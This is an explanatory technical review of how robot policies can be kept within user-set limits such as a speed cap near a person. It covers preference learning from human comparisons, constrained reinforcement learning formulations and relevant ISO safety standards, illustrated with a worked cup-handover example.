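# Keeping Robot Policies Within User-Specified Limits: Learning from Human Preferences and Constrained Reinforcement Learning

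## Robot policies, reinforcement learning and limits set by a user

A robot policy is a rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Engineers can write this rule by hand, but increasingly they have a computer learn it from recorded demonstrations or by trial and error. A learned policy is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and it contains no line that a user could read and edit. A user who wants the robot to stay below a certain speed or keep out of part of the room therefore has to set that limit in another way.

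Two lines of research address how to keep a robot's behaviour within limits set by a user. In preference learning, people judge examples of the robot's behaviour, and an algorithm uses their judgements to infer what they want. In constrained reinforcement learning, someone states the limit as a formal condition, and the training algorithm searches for the best behaviour that meets it.

### How a robot learns a policy

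Both lines of work use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) give the standard definitions in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. At each time step, the robot and its surroundings are in some state s, which for an arm might include the angles and speeds of its joints and the position of anyone nearby. The policy, written π, assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a available in that state. For an arm, an action is typically a set of motor commands. The action leads to a new state, often with some randomness, and yields a reward r(s, a), a single number chosen by a designer to represent progress on the task. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and one complete run is an episode.

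Training aims at the return, the total reward over the trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return, so finishing early increases the return. Because the policy and the world both involve chance, the goal is to maximise the expected return J(π), the average of R over all trajectories the policy might produce.

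One large family of algorithms, policy gradient methods, starts from a policy that acts almost at random. The algorithm runs the policy for a batch of episodes and computes each return. It then shifts the adjustable numbers, written θ, in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[(R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

where E denotes an average over trajectories and b is a baseline, for instance the average return so far. The term ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the change in θ that most increases the probability of the action taken at step t. Multiplying by R − b makes the actions in better-than-average trajectories more likely and those in worse-than-average ones less likely. The algorithm repeats this, often over many millions of steps. Its only information about what is desirable comes from the reward, so a limit that neither changes the reward nor enters as a separate condition has no effect on the result.

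Few robots would survive that many trials, so most happen in simulation. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), from the National Research Council Canada, describes running thousands of simulations in parallel on one graphics processor. A walking policy for a four-legged robot took less than 20 minutes to train, and the real robot then used it to walk in a facility that imitates the lunar surface. The method relies on domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction and mass between simulated runs so that the policy does not depend on one exact set of physical conditions.

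Simulators still don't match reality perfectly. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation* (2026), which moves policies from a simulator to physical UR5e arms, lists differences in dynamics, actuation frequency and mechanical constraints as reasons a policy can do worse on hardware. Engineers can also continue the training on the real machine. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) traces learning on physical robots back to the 1990s, and cites a finding that Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known algorithm, performs worse after transfer from simulation. This gap can cause a robot to break a user's limit. If an arm peaks at 0.24 m/s in the simulator but reaches 0.27 m/s with real motors, a policy that never broke a limit of 0.25 m/s in training would break it in the kitchen.

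Some policies start from imitation instead. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large model that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions. Developers train it on very large sets of demonstrations and then usually collect hundreds more for each new task, according to Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning and human feedback can refine the model afterwards.

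### A cup, a seated person and a speed limit

For example, a robot arm hands a cup to a seated person, and the user wants the arm's hand to move no faster than 0.25 m/s whenever it is within 1 m of the person. The designer tracks violations with a cost, a number that measures behaviour that counts against a limit and is kept separate from the reward. An episode has 100 steps of 0.1 seconds each, and each step over the limit adds a cost of 1.

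Suppose the reward is 1 at the step when the person takes the cup and 0 at all other steps, with γ = 0.99. Two policies bring the hand to the 1 m boundary at step 20 and hold the arm still after the handover.

| | Speed over the last metre | Handover at step | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | 0.5 m/s | 40 | 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67 | 20 |
| Slow policy | 0.25 m/s | 60 | 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55 | 0 |

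Reinforcement learning on the reward alone favours the fast policy because the reward describes the task, the discount factor favours finishing sooner, and neither includes the user's limit. If the state leaves out the distance to the person, no policy can slow the arm only when the person is near, so the arm must either move slowly everywhere or sometimes break the limit.

### Physical, behavioural and personal limits

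The limit on the cup-handing arm is physical and applies to a measurable quantity, as do limits on force, torque (the turning force at a joint) and the region the arm may enter. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a torque limit, ‖τₜ‖ ≤ τ_max at every step t, and point out that exceeding it even once can permanently damage the hardware.

Official figures exist for physical limits near people. The current edition of ISO 10218-2, the international safety standard for industrial robot applications, dates from February 2025 and requires a "reduced speed" function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, quotes the requirement that this speed "shall be no greater than 250 mm/s", which is the 0.25 m/s used in the cup example. The European Union listed the standard in its Official Journal on 7 September 2026, so manufacturers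 who follow it are presumed to meet the safety requirements of the Machinery Directive that it covers. OSHA (1987), the US workplace safety agency, had already cited 10 inches per second (250 mm/s) as the recommended maximum while a technician programs a robot.

Limiting a robot's speed to 250 mm/s does not by itself make it safe. KANBrief's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023), written while the new edition was still a draft, reports that experts agree no speed should be called "collaborative". Force and pressure are what hurt a person in a collision, and the standard has separate values for them. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a German guide to humanoid robot safety, quotes the standard's pain thresholds for impacts that do not trap the body part: 220 N for the abdomen, 280 N for the hand and fingers, and 440 N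 for the thigh and knee. According to *Pain threshold map* by DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers, research on human pain thresholds supplied force and pressure limits for an earlier ISO specification. The 2025 edition of the standard incorporates that specification's content.

Fraunhofer IPA also measured how quickly impact force grows with speed. A 35 kg Unitree G1 humanoid robot swung its hand down about 30 cm in 0.7 seconds and hit the sensor with roughly 190 N, below all three thresholds. When the same movement took half the time, the force rose to about 500 N, above all three. A speed limit is therefore partly a proxy for a force limit, and the right value depends on the robot.

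The cup example falls outside the industrial standard, which ISO (2025) restricts to workplaces with working adults, excluding healthcare, household products and service robots that the public can access. ISO 13482 is a closer fit for a robot that helps someone at home, because it covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots (ISO, 2014). Its replacement, which covers service robots more broadly, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026, according to ISO. The 0.25 m/s limit in the example is therefore a user's choice that happens to match an industrial ceiling.

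Behavioural limits concern how a robot acts, such as "do not pass behind me" or "do not reach across my plate". In the handover experiment in *On-The-Go Robot-to-Human Handovers with a Mobile Manipulator* (2022), the robot approached each seated participant from the right, because earlier work by Dautenhahn and colleagues had found that people are most comfortable with that direction, with no significant difference between left- and right-handers. A designer can often translate such a rule into geometry, but must make decisions that the user never mentioned. For "behind me", the designer has to choose an angle and a distance, and decide whether the zone turns with the chair.

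Personal limits are even harder to write down, because they depend on what feels too close or too fast to a particular person, who may have no number in mind. *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023) reports a study in which 30 users tuned how a robot handed them an object. When they later had to pick out their own handover among variations, their mean score was 0.75 out of 1 for variations in speed, but only 0.58 for the force that triggers release and 0.53 for the location. People seem to be better at recognising their preferred speed than their preferred location. A few users said that some options had been "too fast" or that the robot "came too close", but all of them rated the task highly for trust and safety, so a general question about safety would have missed their objections.

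A limit can belong to more than one kind. The cup-handing limit is physical in form, but its value may be personal, because another user might ask for 0.15 m/s or accept 0.4 m/s.

### Before training, during training and during operation

A user can step in at three moments. The first is before training, when the user, or an engineer acting for the user, writes the limit into the problem. In the cup example, they define the cost and choose a budget d, the total cost allowed. A problem with a reward to maximise and costs to keep within budgets is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Setting a limit this way takes little of the user's time, but it requires a number and a sensor that can measure the quantity being limited.

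During training, the user can watch the robot and react. Bıyık describes methods in which people without technical skill choose the better of two behaviours, rate a behaviour or comment on it in ordinary language. These methods can be used after the robot has left the factory, and the user can give an opinion without specifying a number. Each answer carries little information, so the robot may need a great many of them.

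During operation, a person can press the emergency stop or push the robot's arm away. This lets them object to something no one foresaw, but they must be watching and react in time. Software called a safety filter can also check every action before execution and change any that would break a limit, but it covers only limits that someone has already stated.

These moments can overlap. Bıyık treats a stop or a correction during use as something the policy can learn from, so an intervention changes the robot's later behaviour. The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will affect this kind of learning. In *Auswirkung der neuen gesetzlichen und normativen Regelungen auf Industrieroboter-Systeme*, Malisa and Reiff-Stephan (2025) quote its rule against changes to settings or rules, by the machine or its operator, that could create a hazard. The rule also covers the machine's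 learning phase. On that reading, a user could teach an arm to move more slowly than its safety limit, but not faster.

### The question each approach answers

Preference learning infers what a user wants from their choices. The user sees two handovers and says which was better, and the algorithm fits a reward function that makes the user's answers probable, often using the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of choice. Suppose a user prefers a handover at 0.2 m/s to one at 0.3 m/s, and also to one at 0.1 m/s, which feels too slow. A few such answers place the preferred speed near 0.2 m/s, a figure the user might never have given unprompted. They do not establish whether 0.3 m/s was unacceptable or acceptable but less preferred. Because the robot still maximises the learned reward, a gain elsewhere, such as an earlier delivery, can outweigh a loss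 of comfort.

Constrained reinforcement learning searches for the best policy within a given bound. With a budget of zero, the fast policy in the table is excluded regardless of its return, and the slow one is selected with a return of 0.55. The method cannot detect that a bound is wrong. In the formulation of Kushwaha and colleagues, the budget is a threshold specified as an input to the problem. A policy that always stays within 0.25 m/s will still alarm a person for whom anything above 0.15 m/s is too fast. Some methods therefore use people's judgements to learn the constraint itself.

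## Preferences: learning a reward from a person's comparisons

Much of the work on learning a reward from people's comparisons follows the procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

### The training loop

1. The robot runs its current policy, which at first is close to random, and stores the trajectories.
2. The algorithm picks two trajectory segments, each one or two seconds long, and plays them to the person as video clips.
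3. The person chooses the better clip, calls the two equally good, or declines to compare them. The algorithm discards the pair in the last case and stores the answer otherwise.
4. The algorithm refits the reward model, a neural network that gives each step a learned reward r̂(s, a), so that it predicts the stored answers as well as possible.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using r̂ where a designer's reward would normally go. The loop then returns to step 1.

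In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

The repetition in step 5 matters. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, so it played endless identical rallies. A robot arm has the same problem, because comparisons between its clumsy movements before training carry little information about the quick handovers it will make later, and training pushes the policy towards behaviour that nobody has yet judged.

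### How choices become a reward

Nobody observes the person's reward function, only their choices, so the algorithm needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For each segment, add up the learned rewards of its steps to get a learned return, R̂(A) or R̂(B). The probability that the person prefers A is then

P(A ≻ B) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R̂(A) − R̂(B)]))

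Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. Suppose that handover A slows down near the seated person and handover B does not, and that their learned returns are 3 and 1. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that the user will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88.

To fit the rewards, the algorithm minimises the cross-entropy between these predictions and the actual answers:

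loss = −Σ [μ_A log P(A ≻ B) + μ_B log P(B ≻ A)]

The sum runs over all stored pairs. If the person chose A, then μ_A = 1 and μ_B = 0; if they called the clips equally good, both are 0.5. In the example, the loss increases by 0.13 if the person chooses A and by 2.13 if they choose B. A surprising answer also produces a larger correction. Choosing A pushes the two returns apart with a strength of 0.12, while choosing B pulls them together with a strength of 0.88.

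The person judges whole clips and never marks the step that bothered them. The model infers that step from what the rejected clips have in common across many comparisons. If the person keeps rejecting clips where the robot moves fast near them, the simplest way to reduce the training loss is to lower the reward for fast movement near the person.

People also sometimes press the wrong button. Under the plain formula, a single mistake on an obvious pair could produce a very large loss, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The 0.88 in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84, and no prediction can go above 0.95.

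A difference in learned return measures how consistently someone chooses, not how strongly they feel. A user who always picks 0.20 m/s over 0.25 m/s but only slightly prefers it produces as large a difference as one who finds 0.25 m/s frightening. Bıyık describes an interface that lets people indicate how much more they prefer one option, which recovers some of this missing information. The Bradley-Terry model is itself an assumption about how people choose, and there are alternatives, including one based on regret.

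### The missing zero point

Adding 5 to both learned returns in the example makes them 8 and 6, but the difference is still 2 and the probability is still 0.88. If each clip has 20 steps, adding 0.25 to the reward of every possible step raises every clip's return by 5, so the loss does not change. Comparisons therefore determine the differences between returns but not their zero point.

For training a policy this is mostly harmless. When all episodes have the same length, a constant added to every step raises every policy's return equally, so the best policy remains the best. (If episodes can end early, the constant does matter, because a positive one rewards the robot for dragging things out.)

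Comparisons alone do not determine where a user's limit lies, which is a serious gap when a robot must stay within that limit. Suppose three users all prefer handover A, with a return of 3, to handover B, with a return of 1. The first user would tolerate any handover with a return above 0, the second only those above 2, and the third only those above 4. Both handovers are within the first user's limit, only A is within the second's, and neither is within the third's, yet all three users give the same answers. A hundred more comparisons would place more handovers on the return scale but would not locate any of these users' limits, unless one of the handovers was already known to lie exactly at the limit. Methods that learn a cost from comparisons therefore need extra information, such as safety labels.

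Researchers set the reward's zero point for convenience, without reference to what the user will accept. Christiano and colleagues describe the position of the rewards as "underdetermined" and rescale them to an average of zero, so zero is the robot's average reward. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss that penalises large rewards and abrupt changes between steps, so zero falls wherever it keeps the rewards small.

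Absolute scores would come with a natural cutoff, which comparisons lack. For example, *How to Peel with a Knife* (2026), which tunes a robot that peels real fruit and vegetables, counts a peel as a success if its human quality score is above 3. But Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people can compare consistently much more easily than they can score consistently. Comparisons also worked much better than scores for training their simulated robots, even when the scores were perfectly accurate, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much.

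### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robotics tasks, including running, hopping and reaching. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds per answer. With 700 answers per task, the learned policies nearly matched policies trained directly on the true reward, though training was less stable.

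The same experiments also used a simulated labeller, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of its answers, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way. Human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task, except on a four-legged walker called Ant. There they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The human results come from a single run per task, compared with five for the simulated labeller.

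In the most striking result, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons, which the researchers themselves made in under an hour. There was no true reward to compare the result with, and writing a reward function for a backflip by hand would have been hard. This is the best argument for using comparisons when a user's limit concerns how a robot moves, although a backflip is a goal to reach rather than a limit to stay within.

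### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

An answer to "A or B?" carries at most one bit of information, and most carry less. A company can pay contractors to give seven hundred answers, but a user at home will not give that many to teach an arm to pass them a cup. Each answer also takes time because the person has to watch both options first. Active query selection tries to reduce the number of questions by picking the most informative pairs.

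Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) presented an early version of this approach for robots in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. It asks the person to compare two trajectories, which it constructs so that the answer should rule out the largest volume of those functions. In an autonomous driving task, it converged faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories. The team then tested it with real people.

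Removing volume does not take into account whether the person can answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) replaces it with information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward:

I(q; ω) = H(q) − E_ω[H(q | ω)]

Here q is the answer, ω stands for the parameters of the reward function, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer, and the second is small when the person would find the question easy, whatever their true reward function.

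Suppose the robot considers two kinds of user equally likely. One prefers slow handovers to fast ones by a reward difference of 2, and the other prefers fast to slow by the same amount. If the robot shows a slow and a fast handover, it cannot predict which the user will pick, so H(q) = 1 bit. Either kind of user would pick the handover they prefer 88% of the time, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so the answer gives the robot 0.47 bits of information about the user. After three answers in favour of slow handovers, the odds that the user is the first kind are about 400 to 1. Now suppose the robot shows two handovers that differ only in the tilt of the cup, which neither kind of user cares about. The robot again cannot predict the answer, but both kinds of user would pick at random, so the answer gives it no information about which kind the user is.

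In simulations, learning was faster when questions were chosen by information gain than by volume removal, and users in tests with a Fetch robot found the information-gain questions easier. Bıyık, one of the method's developers, says it improved data efficiency tenfold. The same mathematics gives a rule for when to stop asking. Christiano and colleagues chose questions more crudely, by training several reward models and asking about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

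Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use information gain to choose questions for a robot arm that carries a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as the tilt of the cup and the distance to the person. The robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people tend to neglect some features. The method discards what the robot learned about those features and keeps the rest, so the questions concentrate on the neglected features. With a simulated labeller, this recovered 13% more reward than standard active learning after five questions, averaged over 20 settings.

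They then ran a study in which 12 people answered ten questions per task. Discarding the unreliable beliefs improved the learned reward, and so did telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about. The experimenters had told everyone the four objectives in advance, so the study measured how well comparisons convey a known preference. It did not test whether comparisons can uncover a preference the person has never put into words. Participants rated physical demand at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 31.7 in a separate group that had taught a robot by moving its arm. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

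The study showed its clips in simulation because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe without a safety filter, and with a filter the person sees only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues note that reward models fitted to such filtered data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. A robot can learn where a user's limit lies only if the user sees some behaviour beyond it, and simulation is the safest place to show that behaviour.

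Even good questions cannot teach the robot a preference if the reward model lacks the relevant feature. For example, if distance to the person is not an input, the robot cannot learn to keep its distance, however many comparisons the person makes. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, learned features from the behaviours that 25 people chose to try out while customising a small home robot. In a second study with 42 other people, these features captured preferences in fewer interactions than features learned from the robot's behaviour alone. The method assumes that every behaviour on offer completes the task without errors, so it learns people's preferences among acceptable behaviours, and the limits on what is acceptable must be set separately.

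### Preference training on robots today

Recent projects differ in who answers the comparisons, and their results are most informative about real users when real people answer. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used people's answers, as did Nayak and colleagues. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) relied mainly on a simulated labeller.

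| | Who answered | Comparisons | Where the policy ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torne and colleagues, real tasks | People | 239 to 325 pairs per task, each judged on several criteria | Real Franka arm |
| Nayak and colleagues | People | 350 pairs | Simulated off-road vehicle |
| Cao and colleagues, human test | Five volunteers | 400 pairs | Simulated arm |
| Cao and colleagues, robot test | Simulated labeller | 50 pairs every 5,000 training steps | Real Franka arm, after training in simulation |

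Torne and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, an openly available VLA, on four tasks: putting a cube in a bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. Annotators watched two complete runs and compared them separately on criteria such as speed, smoothness and damage, including some the annotators named themselves. The team used the Bradley-Terry loss for each criterion to train a single reward model, which takes the criterion's name as text. Because ordinary reinforcement learning needs too many trials on real hardware, they instead trained the VLA to reproduce recorded runs with each run's scores written into its instruction. At test time, they asked for high scores.

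Over 20 trials per task, the resulting policies succeeded 75% of the time on average, compared with 37% for the next best method, imitation of successful runs. Policies trained on a single "which is better overall?" question succeeded only 34% of the time, even with roughly as many answers. On the toast task, the gap was 70% to 10%. Annotators had no clear way to rank toast runs overall when, for example, one run picked up the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and another used the spatula but dropped the toast.

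Separate criteria help a user with a limit because speed cannot make up for damage within a single answer. However, they don't supply a zero point. Torne and colleagues standardise the scores, so requesting a carefulness of 2 means requesting behaviour two standard deviations more careful than the average recorded run. If most of those runs were careless, that may still not be careful enough.

Cao and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by starting from a rough reward r₀, which can be written by an engineer or a language model or learned from demonstrations. The comparisons only train a correction r′, so that r̂ = r₀ + r′. On a real arm that had to pick up a block and carry it to a target, their policy succeeded in 95% of trials after 800,000 training steps in simulation, while PEBBLE, the preference method they built on, succeeded in none. Their method also learned faster in a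 test with volunteers, but the screen showed each clip's total reward above it as a reference, so the test is weaker evidence about human judgement than it appears.

A deduction in r₀ for moving fast near the person could express a user's limit, but the correction r′ could cancel it. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of r₀ so that it rewarded the wrong behaviour, training still reached 100% success on a simulated task, because r′ learned to cancel the reversed reward. This helps when the rough reward is wrong, but a user who kept choosing the faster handover, perhaps without thinking about safety, could cancel the speed deduction in the same way.

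Nayak and colleagues asked annotators to tick reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and trained the reward model to predict both the choices and the reasons. They added the learned reward, at a fixed weight, to an ordinary navigation reward. At the lower of two weights, a reward model trained on choices alone gave a success rate of 66.7%. Adding both the reasons and the penalty on large, uneven rewards raised it to 78.3% and increased the average clearance from obstacles from 1.82 to 1.99. In a blind test, three annotators preferred the resulting behaviour. However, the penalty without the reasons did about as well in that test, at 68.3% against 67.2% for the two together, so much of the benefit may come from a smoother reward. Although average clearance increased, the method does not specify a minimum distance.

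### Tuning without a reward model

Much recent work on VLAs skips the reward model altogether. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which comes from language models, changes the policy itself so that preferred trajectories become more probable. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) gives the reason for its appeal in robotics, which is that fitting a reward and then running reinforcement learning on it scales poorly. In DPO, the probability of preferring A is

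P(A ≻ B) = σ(β [log π(A)/π_ref(A) − log π(B)/π_ref(B)])

where σ is the logistic function, π(A) is the probability that the policy gives to the actions in A, π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before tuning, and β is a constant. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the change in a trajectory's log-probability in place of its learned return. Only the difference between A and B counts, so the zero point is missing here as well.

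The "preferences" in these projects often don't come from people. *NORA-1.5* (2025) generates them using a model that predicts the results of actions and a measure of how far each action is from an expert's. It also runs the tuned VLA on a real arm. *STARE-VLA* (2025) pairs successful trajectories with failed ones, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare images of a simulated arm. Such methods can make a robot more capable, but they account for a user's wish for slower handovers only if someone builds it into the program that generates the preferences.

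People rarely get to compare a good and a bad action from the same situation on a real robot, because an arm that has dropped a cup cannot return to the moment before and try something else. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for such pairs. A person takes over when the robot gets into difficulty, and the method marks the ten steps before the takeover as undesirable and the person's actions as desirable. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) turns takeovers into comparisons between short sequences of actions and uses them to steer a VLA while it runs, without changing the VLA.

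## Constraints: the forms a limit can take and what each one permits

A constraint directly specifies a user's limit, which cannot be determined from comparisons alone. However, a request such as "stay below 0.25 m/s near me" can be formalized as several different constraints, some of which permit behaviour that the user would object to.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Most of this work builds on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Routledge, the publisher, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The controller maximises one objective subject to constraints on the others.

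For a robot, a CMDP consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor of ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a cost c(s, a) that is never negative and a budget d. The problem is to

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where E is again the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. The first examples below leave costs undiscounted and write C for the total cost of one episode.

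Altman showed that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy needs only the current state to choose an action, but Kushwaha and colleagues note that it may have to choose at random. Suppose the fast and slow handovers from the introduction were the only options and the budget were 2. The slow policy costs 0 and returns 0.55. The fast policy costs 20, and using it in one episode out of ten raises the average cost to 2 and the average return to 0.56. The best permitted solution is therefore to approach one person in ten at twice the speed limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object to CMDPs in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* because an optimal policy can mix rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent, overly cautious behaviour.

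What a limit permits also depends on how the cost is defined. In the cup example, each step over the limit adds 1 to the cost, whether the hand moves at 0.26 m/s or 2 m/s. A policy allowed two such steps would gain most by moving at the motors' top speed during both. A cost that grows with the excess speed would weaken that incentive.

### Two policies with the same average cost

Two more policies for carrying the cup both have an average cost of 2 per episode. Policy A has a cost of 40 in 5 episodes out of 100 and 0 in the other 95, perhaps because its camera occasionally misses the person and the arm then spends four seconds above the limit. Policy B has a cost of 2 in every episode, which means the arm spends a fifth of a second above the limit each time. Each of the other forms of constraint would either permit only one of these policies or rule out both.

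| Form | Condition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average of C is at most 2 | Passes (2) | Passes (2) |
| Chance constraint | At least 95% of episodes have no breach | Passes (95%) | Fails (0%) |
| Conditional value at risk | Average of C over the worst 5% of episodes is at most 2 | Fails (40) | Passes (2) |
| Per-episode budget | C is at most 2 in every episode | Fails | Passes |
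| State-wise constraint | No breach at any step | Fails | Fails |

### Limits on rare or severe breaches

A chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

P(sₜ is in the safe set at every step t) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, policy A just passes. It would still pass if each of its bad episodes had a cost of 100 instead of 40, because the condition depends only on how many episodes contain a breach.

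Another version limits the probability that the cost C exceeds a budget d: P(C > d) ≤ α. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses this form. With d = 2 and α = 0.05, both cup policies pass, policy B because its cost never exceeds 2. A claim that a robot is "95% safe" therefore means little without a definition of "unsafe".

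Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures how bad the bad episodes are. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) define it as

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed, so the formula averages cost over the worst fraction α of episodes. For policy A, the result falls from 40 at α = 0.05 to 20 at α = 0.1 and 2 at α = 1, where it equals the ordinary average.

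Some papers use α for the share of episodes left out, so the same worst 5% appears as α = 0.95. Jiang and colleagues use the name CVaR for the expected excess over the budget, E[max(C − d, 0)], which is 1.9 for policy A and 0 for policy B. A threshold therefore can't be safely copied from one paper to another without checking which definition it belongs to.

Policies like A also arise in real training runs. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with 1,000 steps per episode and a cost budget of 25. On one task, a widely used algorithm called constrained policy optimisation (CPO) had an average cost of 19, which is within the budget, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. It also earned a return of only 2.9, against about 25 for three algorithms whose average cost exceeded the budget.

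Stricter forms of constraint did not solve the problem. When Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of them on that task, the return fell towards zero while the worst-10% average stayed above about 130. On simulated running and walking tasks, however, several methods earned high returns while keeping the worst episodes within budget. This is probably because a walking robot can often be safe and successful in the same episode, whereas the navigating robot rarely was. But all the tasks with good results were locomotion tasks, so something else about them could explain the gap.

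Moghimi and Ávila Pires had more success on a different navigation task, driving a simulated car to a goal. With an expected-cost constraint, their agent kept its average cost just below the budget but often exceeded the budget in single episodes, sometimes more than doubling it. When they penalised only the cost above the budget, the expected excess fell almost to zero for a fairly small loss of return. They measured the excess over the budget rather than the worst 10% of episodes, so their result doesn't contradict Tetteh and Fleming's, but it suggests that controlling bad episodes need not ruin performance.

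### Limits for every episode and every step

A per-episode budget removes the average altogether:

P(C ≤ d) = 1

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of landing an aircraft, where a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares this form with an expected budget in a small problem. At each step, the agent can go left, which earns 1 and does 1 unit of damage, or go right and stop. Under a per-episode budget of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then stops, so the damage is always 5. Under an expected budget of 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Damage and return still average 5, but about a third of episodes exceed the budget, and one in six does at least 10 units of damage.

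A per-episode budget requires some memory. An arm that may exceed the speed limit twice has to act differently depending on whether it has already done so, and its joint angles do not contain that information. Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget z to the state. Without discounting, z starts at d and falls by the cost of each step:

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ

The policy can then become more careful as z approaches zero. The budget is also now an input, so users can benefit from being able to change it. Sootla and colleagues found that a policy trained with one budget could work with others, and Moghimi and Ávila Pires varied a trained agent's budget without retraining it. With either method, a user could tighten a limit after the robot arrives, if training covered a suitable range.

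Expected budgets can conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, which ordinary reinforcement learning relies on. The principle says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the robot has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that under a constraint on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate this principle, whereas constraints on each individual path avoid the problem. Intuitively, an expected budget is shared among all the ways an episode might go, so how boldly the arm should move in one situation can depend on how much of the budget it would have used in situations that never arose.

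A state-wise constraint is stricter still. It applies to each step separately:

P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t

With the cup example's 0-or-1 cost and ξ = 0, the hand may never exceed the speed limit near the person. The torque and industrial speed limits in the introduction have this form. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet a budget on expected cost and still take isolated unsafe actions, which a state-wise constraint would exclude.

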